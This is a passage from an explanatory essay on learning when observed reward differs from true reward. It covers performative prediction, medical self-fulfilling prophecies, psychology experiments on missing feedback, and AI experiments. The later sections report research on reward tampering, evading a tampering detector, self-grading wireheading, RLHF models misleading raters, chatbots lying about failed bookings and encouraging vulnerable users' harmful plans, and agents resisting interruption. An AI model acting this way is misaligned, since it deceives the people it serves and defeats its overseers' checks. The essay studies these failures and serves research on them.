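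Under the same idea, a desk that opens on half of all evenings would test opening on 55% and 45% of them, waiting for demand to settle each time. The rewards would be 0.076 and 0.051, so the desk would open more often. Retraining from the same starting point would instead cut the share of evenings it opens to 37.5%.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. Rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the policy, and at a limited rate.
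2. Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
3. The objective includes a bonus for choosing randomly, and this bonus is strong compared with the environment's reaction.

The bonus makes the resulting policy maximise reward plus randomness, so it may not be the policy with the highest reward. Chen and Huang found that it still did better than retraining in a simulated environment, whether or not they counted the bonus.

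The method also needs many deployments. Their number grows with the fourth power of the precision, so coming within 0.1 of the optimum takes about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A simulator can run that many, but a help desk that had to wait three months for its customers to react each time would need about 2,500 years.

To avoid trying as many settings, Miller and colleagues suggest estimating how the data respond to the model and then calculating the best model from that estimate. If the manager knows that evening demand is proportional to opening hours, measuring demand well at one setting is enough to find the factor of 0.75 and see that opening every evening is best. The calculation can give the wrong answer if the assumed form of the response is wrong.

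### When no single policy is stable

Repeated retraining sometimes fails to converge. Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability that a road will be congested. If the forecast is above 50%, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they all use it and it fills up. A service that retrains on yesterday's traffic alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and is wrong every day. No forecast is stable under retraining, but a forecast of 50% has the lowest squared error, 0.25, compared with 1 for the alternating forecasts.

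Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the service choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Here, an even mixture of forecasts just above and just below 50% is very nearly stable. They prove that if any learning algorithm has low ordinary regret, a random choice among the models it produces is close to stable, however people respond to predictions. The distance from stability is at most the algorithm's regret per round. Low ordinary regret is therefore evidence of stability, but it may not be evidence of a good policy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that, under the stricter conditions of earlier work, a stable mixture can be turned into a single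 stable model.

Policies are harder to compare when they make decisions over time, because each policy also affects which states it reaches. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability for mixtures of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if, to a first approximation, no small change to its policies would earn more. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm always approaches local stability, even if the environment responds abruptly, and that global stability may be impossible.

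A two-step version of Mandal's example shows why. At each step, a traveller goes left or right. One direction is safe at both steps and the other is fatal. The environment sets the safe direction to whichever one gives the traveller's policy the lower chance of survival. Suppose the traveller mixes two policies that choose almost evenly, one leaning very slightly left and the other right. Each direction is then safe half the time, and the traveller survives about one time in four.

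Always going left at the first step, without changing the second, would still give a survival rate of one in four. But always going left at both steps would raise it to one in two in the same environments, so the mixture is locally but not globally stable. If the traveller actually adopted that policy, the environment would respond by making right the safe direction, and the traveller would never survive. Mandal proves that every mixture in this example falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

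Global stability is approximately achievable if transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed values under every policy. The remaining gap is at most about γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9 and the highest possible total reward is 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the environment reacts very little. Mandal's lower limit on the gap, for learners with limited observations, is only about 0.01 with these numbers, so the actual gap may be much smaller than 9. Even full global stability does not guarantee a high reward, since a help desk that has closed every evening is globally stable.

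### Predictions that stay accurate while patients do worse

Doctors often use a model's forecast to decide whom to treat, and the treatment then affects the outcome the model predicted. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such a model can harm patients and still predict well after deployment.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with an end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with good forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

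The usual measure of how well a model separates patients is the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, it changes like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Total survivors | AUC |
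|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

The model looks better after deployment because 20 more patients have died, all of them in the group with poor forecasts.

A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual survival rates, would at first reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. The hospital might then retrain the model. The new model predicts 30%, the hospital again withholds treatment, and 30% survive. The model is now well calibrated and performatively stable, but the 20 extra deaths continue. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either it has changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome.

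A beneficial model can look worse after deployment. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors treat it, and heart attacks in that group fall to 15. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that had prevented 15 heart attacks. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that the more a model improves outcomes, the more biased its measured performance becomes.

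Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their formal results for a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everybody or nobody and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. In their simulations, some harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when treatment effects were moderate. They used no patient data, so their work shows that this failure can happen under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

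Withholding treatment also removes the evidence that could correct the forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not notice, because none of them would receive it.

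Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen clinicians can use the model and the others cannot. The trial compares the outcomes of the two groups' patients, regardless of the model's accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, it would show 100 survivors per 200 patients with the model and 120 without. Randomising clinicians varies the whole treatment policy, much as online marketplaces sometimes test a change on entire regions. Another option is to keep hiding the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients, which allows accurate monitoring for as long as the model is in use. But this may put those patients at risk once clinicians rely on the model.

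## Experiments with people who see results only for what they choose

A hospital that withholds a treatment does not learn how its untreated patients would have done with it. Psychologists create the same gap in the laboratory by showing people only the results of their own choices. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they can measure what people get wrong because of the missing results. The payoffs people see are accurate and do not change in response to anyone's behaviour, so these experiments are evidence about unseen reward, not about how people cope with corrupted scores or with an environment that adapts to them.

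### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes how people and organisations tend to repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. They discover when they have overestimated an option, because they keep choosing it, but when they underestimate one, they stop choosing it and never find out that they were wrong.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays +3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of +1. A large group of learners each try the risky option once. Those who win 3 keep choosing it, and the average of their results approaches +1. Those who lose 1 drop it for good and go on believing that it pays −1. Half the group ends up with each belief, so the average belief is

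½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

when the true value is +1. Nobody misremembered a result, and nobody is left with an overestimate. The learners who dropped the option also forgo an average of 1 point in every later round.

If everyone who lost had to try once more, half of them would win 3 and keep the option. Only a quarter of the group would then still believe the option pays −1, and the average belief would rise to 0.5. But if the option were bad, paying +1 or −3, each learner who lost at first would lose another point on average by trying again. Denrell and March find the same trade-off more generally. Learners who adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory are more willing to take up risky and new options, but they also stay longer with bad ones.

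### Sampling less instead of stopping

The bias arises even if learners never drop an option. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it cannot otherwise fill its positions. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes a learner who draws two results from an option with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner then draws ten more if the two results average more than 0, and only one more otherwise.

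If the first two results average +1, the expected final average is 1/6, because they are two of twelve results. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because they are two of only three. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners finish with an average below zero. The paper proves that when learners draw more results after better first results, the expected final average is too low for any distribution of payoffs. Learners who draw more after bad results, like an inspector who revisits poor restaurants more often than good ones, end up too optimistic. Both biases fade as results accumulate.

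These learners only average their results. A Bayesian learner also accounts for how little evidence a small sample provides. Suppose half of all new options are worth +1 per use and half are worth −1, and the first use gives the right impression 75% of the time. Learners who get a good impression keep using the option and learn its true value, while those who get a bad impression stop. The learners who stop correctly believe that the option has a 25% chance of being good, so they value it at −0.5.

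| First impression | True value | Share of learners | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | 37.5% | +1 |
| Good | −1 | 12.5% | −1 |
| Bad | Either | 50% | −0.5 |

The beliefs average 0, the true average of all the options, yet 62.5% of learners have a negative belief. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the same happens when true values and payoffs follow normal distributions. So if most people in a survey were pessimistic about new options, that would not show that they had reasoned badly.

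### Beans that people stop eating

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested the effect with a computer game about beans. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles, and eating one adds or removes 10 units of energy. Players see 36 beans three times each and decide each time whether to eat. The screen shows a bean's effect only if the player eats it. No simple rule separates good beans from bad ones, so players have to learn which combinations of shape and speckles are good. Afterwards they sort beans into good and bad without feedback.

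In the first experiment, 88 students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. As the game went on, they had eaten fewer bad beans but no larger share of the good ones.

Fazio and colleagues tested whether people learn the bad beans better because bad results are more memorable. They ran the game with 208 students and showed some of them what each rejected bean would have done. These students learned good and bad beans equally well, while those without the extra feedback learned the bad beans better. If memory were the cause, both groups should have learned the bad beans better. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, so the missing feedback changed which mistakes people made more than how many.

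Missing feedback did not explain all of the pessimism, however. Students also tended to classify new beans as bad, and full feedback did not change this.

Two further experiments made some players bolder. In one, with 137 students, half the players gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while the other half gained 2 or lost 10. The first group accepted 73% of beans and the second 63%, and the gap between accuracy on good beans and accuracy on bad beans was smaller in the first group. The other experiment, with 130 students, used puzzles about animals looking for food to encourage boldness and puzzles about animals fleeing predators to encourage caution. The results showed a similar pattern.

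The most direct test gave some students false advice. Before playing, 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Students wrongly told that these beans were good tried them, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as students who had been correctly warned. Most students wrongly told that the beans were bad kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters, so they saw nothing that contradicted the advice. In the final test, this group did much worse on these beans than any other group. Among students for whom the beans were good, the number of times they ate them correlated at 0.89 with their final accuracy.

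### Learning traps

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses the term "learning trap" for a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. In its experiments, people collected honey from cartoon bees that varied in four features, such as number of legs and body pattern. Bees with one combination of two features, for example six legs and a striped body, were dangerous, and people lost 3 points for collecting from them. They earned 1 point for collecting from any other bee.

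In each round of 16 bees, four are dangerous. A player who knows the rule harvests from the other 12 and earns 12 points. A trapped player, who avoids every six-legged bee, harvests from eight and earns 8 points. Both earn 1 point per harvest, so their average observed reward is identical. The trapped player's record doesn't include the four safe bees they avoided.

*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of players learned the two-feature rule when they saw results only for the bees they approached. Most players learned it when they got feedback on every bee. Rich and Gureckis think early losses lead players to attend to one feature and ignore the rest. Players then avoid every bee with the suspect feature, including the ones that would show them their mistake.

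Rich and Gureckis tried three ways to keep players out of the trap of relying on a single feature. They made the results partly random, hid some features at random, and gave each bee its own distinguishing marks. None of these changes helped players find the correct two-feature rule. Where fewer players relied on a single feature, fewer also found the correct rule, so the changes seem to have made the task harder in general.

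Li and colleagues confirmed the basic result with 215 people online. Without full feedback, 39% relied on a single feature in the final test. Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that the special combination earned 3 points and every other bee cost 1. With these payoffs, 52% of players found the two-feature rule without full feedback. In a second experiment with 198 people, only 27% did, close to the 17% to 28% who found it with the original payoffs, though far fewer relied on a single feature. Telling players in advance how common dangerous bees were had no lasting effect.

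Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention. Another possible explanation is the hot stove effect. With the original payoffs, players who judge bees only by their legs make all their mistakes on bees they avoid, so they never see those mistakes. With reversed payoffs, the same players approach four bees that earn 3 and four that cost 1. Half their results are losses, which show them that the rule is wrong.

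What people happen to see first also matters. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) varied the order of the first 24 bees for 456 people. In one version, players met a dangerous bee before they had seen every kind of safe bee, which made it look as if a single feature predicted danger. In another, they met all the safe kinds first. The table shows which rule players used in the final test.

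| Feedback | Early order | Correct rule | One-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every bee | Random | 72% | 5% |
| On every bee | Danger before some safe kinds | 72% | 8% |
| On every bee | All safe kinds first | 84% | 4% |
| Only on bees approached | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only on bees approached | Danger before some safe kinds | 40% | 43% |
| Only on bees approached | All safe kinds first | 54% | 29% |

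An unlucky order doubled the share of players who were trapped, but only when feedback was incomplete. Showing all the safe kinds first did not trap a smaller share of players than a random order did. With about 75 players in each group, the difference between 21% and 29% could easily be due to chance.

### Escaping by watching somebody else

People in a learning trap rarely escape through more practice. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which fewer than 5% of trapped players escaped during extensive further play. Hayes, Young and colleagues had more success when they let people watch another player's choices.

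In the first experiment, 174 people played four rounds of the bee game. After those rounds, about a third knew the correct rule and another third were trapped, relying on a single feature. Each person then watched a fictitious player make 32 choices, without seeing the results. When the fictitious player followed the correct rule, nearly 40% of trapped players adopted it. When the fictitious player relied on the same feature as the trapped player, 93% of trapped players kept relying on it. Every player who already knew the correct rule kept it, whichever rule they watched.

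In a second experiment with 150 people, some trapped players watched somebody who relied on the other relevant feature. That rule earns no more than their own, but about 30% of these players still found the correct rule. Seeing somebody approach bees they had been avoiding probably prompted them to try those bees, since nobody had shown them the correct rule to copy. Watching somebody helps only if that person has different habits, because a player who watches somebody in the same trap learns nothing new.

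### Gambles repeated hundreds of times

The hot stove effect makes people avoid options that occasionally turn out badly. Relying on a few recent results can make people favour those options, because a small sample often misses rare outcomes. Suppose one button pays 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2, while another always pays 3. The risky button pays more 80% of the time, so people who rely on small samples should prefer it, while people who give up on it after a few zeros should prefer the safe one.

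Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, gave 42 students in Kyoto this problem and two others, with 400 choices in each. The buttons had no labels, and students saw only the payoff from the button they pressed. Greg Barron and Ido Erev had earlier used the same three problems, with 48 people in each.

| Better button | Other button | Chose better button, Barron and Erev | Chose better button, Fujikawa |
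|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for certain | 63% | 48% |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for certain | 28% | 22% |

In the last problem, both habits favour the certain 3 points, and people mostly chose that option. In the first problem, the habits favour different options. Barron and Erev's 63% suggests that reliance on small samples is the stronger habit, while Fujikawa concludes from the 48% that the two are about equally important. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment removed one habit while leaving the other in place. Individuals also varied widely around the average. On the first problem, six of Fujikawa's 42 students pressed the better button at most twice in 400 choices. Two of them never pressed it, so a bad result from it cannot explain why they avoided it.

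Comparing people who see both results with people who see only one gives a clearer measure. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* makes this comparison for options that improve or worsen over time. In the second period of the task, people who saw only their own results chose the best option 67% of the time when an option had worsened and 44% when it had improved. For people who saw both results, the figures were 64% and 52%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 12, which suggests that missing feedback caused about half of it. Even when people could see the improvements, they responded to them more slowly than to declines.

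Circumstances can also weaken the hot stove effect. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, its strength depends on whether people can take precautions, such as turning off the stove, and whether they think the same misfortune could happen again.

### Filling in the missing results

Missing feedback does not always lead to worse decisions. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that learning from selective and biased feedback did not impair people's performance. They also found that people reconstruct their experience from what they know about the task, rather than simply storing the results they see. Three later experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, support the more specific idea that people remember an unseen result as whichever result they think most likely.

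At the selective help desk, a manager who thinks that each hard case would probably have failed would remember all 600 rejected cases as failures. If staff could have solved 40% of them, the memory is wrong but rejecting them was still right, because 40% is below the break-even point. If staff could have solved 70%, rejecting them was a mistake, but the manager would take the 600 imagined failures as evidence that it was right.

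### Biased beliefs and poor decisions

This distinction matters for a common objection to the experiments, that people may be right to avoid what has hurt them because trying it again could bring another bad result. As with the help-desk manager's trial of hard cases, whether they are right depends on how many later choices could benefit. If one more use would settle whether the option is good, the Bayesian learner with a bad first impression should stop when only two uses are left but try again when 100 are. The learner's belief is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the belief alone whether avoiding the option is a mistake.

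In the first bean experiment, some caution was reasonable. Players started with 100 units of energy and could not go above that, so an early good bean gained them almost nothing, while a bad one took away 10. The energy cap cannot be the whole explanation, because Fazio and colleagues found the same asymmetry when players started from zero and tried to gain points. In the version where good beans added 2 points and bad ones took away 10, eating a bean was worth it for the immediate points only if the player was at least 83% sure it was good. A player who avoided doubtful beans in that version could have many false beliefs and still be choosing sensibly.

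The learning traps are harder to justify. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a player who was trapped after two rounds had 64 learning trials left, and the safe kind of bee that the player wrongly avoided would appear in 16 of them. Approaching it once would lose the player 3 points if it was dangerous. If it was safe, the player could keep approaching it and gain 16 points in total. Trying it was therefore worthwhile for anyone who thought it had more than about a 16% chance of being safe. With incomplete feedback, players who mostly relied on one feature averaged 98 points at the end, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the correct rule. Both averages include the 50 points everyone started with.

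Those 25 points were worth 25 pence. In Fujikawa's first problem, always pressing the safe button cost a student about 20 US cents on average. With so little at stake, people may not bother to explore, or they may explore freely because mistakes cost little. We don't yet know how they would behave if a mistake could lose them their job.

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) found that preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. But exploring in such a task can reduce reward, so the children's more accurate beliefs did not necessarily bring them a higher reward.

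## Experiments with trained AI systems

In experiments with trained AI systems, researchers train the system on the observed reward and record the true reward separately. These experiments can therefore show what a learner does when its score is wrong, which the bean and bee games could not.

### One corrupt tile

Everitt and colleagues tested their theory of corrupt rewards on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. The researchers compared a Q-learner, a more random softmax learner and quantilisers with different thresholds. The table shows averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

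| Learner | Observed, one goal tile | True, one goal tile | Observed, four goal tiles | True, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, the Q-learner and the quantilisers had the same observed reward, so nobody could have told from it that the quantilisers' true reward was about 80 times higher.

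The quantiliser's results also varied widely between runs, because it sometimes settled on the corrupt tile. A quantiliser that chose evenly among the tiles above the threshold would earn 0.72 on average with four goal tiles, which is close to the simulated results. With one goal tile it would earn 0.45, but the quantiliser with the higher threshold earned only 0.05. Both thresholds allow the same two tiles in that case, so an even choice between them does not explain the shortfall.

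### A reward the agent can push around

In most simulations, the program passes the reward directly to the agent, so the agent cannot interfere with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world without this protection. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block distorts only the next reward, while moving the other distorts all later rewards.

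In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | True reward per episode |
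|---|---|---|
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |

The 6% in the first row is a baseline for accidental collisions, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

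An approval score rates an action by all its consequences, so the agent does not need to plan ahead. Agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks, but they still tampered when they came across them. The last method removes this incentive to tamper too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks for feedback on the other and learns only from that feedback. This is a limited form of the decoupled feedback in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, because the agent asks about another action in its current state rather than about a distant state.

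Suppose that collecting apples deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An agent that requests a score for the action it took receives 1 for collecting apples and 10 for tampering. If it instead requests a score for an independently chosen action, and tampers half the time, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action is being scored. Collecting apples then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to collect apples.

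Uesato and colleagues prove that the distortion cancels out of the expected update if it adds the same amount to every answer's score, but this protection can fail otherwise. For example, if tampering raised only the score for tampering, the average scores would be 1 for apples and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper.

A good measure can stop working once it becomes part of the reward. When Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector on an agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

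These results come from one main task, with only two training runs for most methods. The approval scores came from a program that had already learned the task from the true reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that decoupling removes an incentive to tamper when the supervisor judges actions accurately, but it did not test whether people could judge actions that well.

### Learners that change their own data

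A news site may judge its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning what its readers like, or by changing who visits and what they like in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. The accuracy figure is correct in both cases, but the site wanted only the first kind of improvement. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies which training methods lead to the second kind.

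In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. They set the learner to value only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would mean it had learned to exploit its effect on its own future rewards.

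A standard learner almost always defected, as intended. But with the same rewards, large populations often learned to cooperate under population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This replacement step compares the results of whole policies, as the evolutionary model of Newcomb's problem does, and cooperators do better by that comparison.

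Even a single Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous action, so its record consisted mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. A learner that one-boxes for 100 rounds and then two-boxes for 100 rounds gets the same kind of record.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of a learner's cooperation went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without population-based training, but still reached 20% in some small populations.

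The remedy did not work well on a simulated news site, where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected how likely they were to return. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Compared with other recommenders of the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

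Krueger and colleagues built these reactions into the simulation, so it is not evidence of how strongly real readers respond. But it does show that changing the training method can alter how a system affects its users even if the measure of success stays the same. A developer who has checked a recommender may need to check it again after changing only the training method.

### Language models that grade themselves

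Developers increasingly use language models to evaluate their own answers during training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when such a grade becomes the reward. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself.

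When the Llama model's grades of its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the gap was near zero or negative when the grade did not affect the reward, but the gap for film reviews was about 0.20 when it did.

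The 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. The outside measure compares a summary with a reference text, and even training directly on it produced a score of only 0.20, so a model could give a decent summary a reasonable grade and still appear to have graded it far too high. Comparing the first two conditions mostly avoids this problem, because both use the same prompts and accuracy measure. The extra inflation must come from letting the grade set the reward, although worse summaries probably account for some of the larger gap.

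Grade inflation did not always replace real work. Mistral gave itself inflated grades but still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so checking only whether it could do arithmetic would not have revealed the inflation.

### Training on human approval

The model in the self-grading experiment could simply choose a high number, but a model that learns from human approval has to persuade a human evaluator. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether models learn to do this when nobody intends them to.

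The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. For the question task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to learn a reward, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the raters, who usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

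They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

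| Training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. In the first row, raters did worse than chance. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

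The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on answers both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the training, so a few easily fooled raters cannot explain the result. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could still pass every test a rater wrote.

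Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The damage therefore came from the difference between what the training rewarded and what was correct, not from the training algorithm.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that researchers deliberately trained to write them under certain conditions, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. Catching planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch deception that arises by accident.

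Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and raters with more time would probably catch more errors. But companies often collect ratings under even tighter time pressure. The general-preference result is especially informative because the training data came from a common source that nobody had designed to be exploitable.

### A few easily influenced users

The model in that experiment had no information about individual raters, but a chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can also learn which users are easy to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on simulated users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of conversations.

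The experiments used four kinds of conversation, in which users asked a chatbot for therapy-like support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or an opinion on politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could see only what the chatbot told them. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the failure, and within a few rounds of training it often claimed to have made the booking. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour when users rewarded it for doing so.

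At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for therapy. They then reduced the share of these vulnerable users to 2% and gave them different personal backgrounds from the rest. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating the other 98% appropriately. Someone reading 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

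Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same after training as before. Adding safety examples did not help much in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it did make the chatbot look safer on the standard tests.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking conversations, filtering led the chatbot to stop lying that bookings had succeeded and start talking users out of booking, which also avoided a thumbs down but was harder to recognise as harmful.

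An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the users were language models instructed on what to reward, not real people. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users whose ratings reward harm, but it doesn't measure how large this group is among real users. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

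### Rare tampering and a return to the gridworlds

Training a model on tasks with easy loopholes can lead it to exploit more serious ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks whose rewards were increasingly easy to exploit. In new tasks, some of the models rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though they did so less than 1% of the time. Neither further training on good behaviour nor training the models to be harmless eliminated the rewriting.

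Whether a low rate of tampering matters depends on the number of attempts. If a model tampered once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time. A training run with a million attempts would contain about 1,000 cases. If each earned an unusually high reward, further training could make tampering more common.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of small grid tasks that DeepMind researchers had designed in 2017 to test AI safety. The models received no special training. Each task has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted.

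| Task | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a penalised shortcut even when unsupervised | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Water tomatoes, not just make them look watered | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Complete laps of a boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Allow an interruption | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

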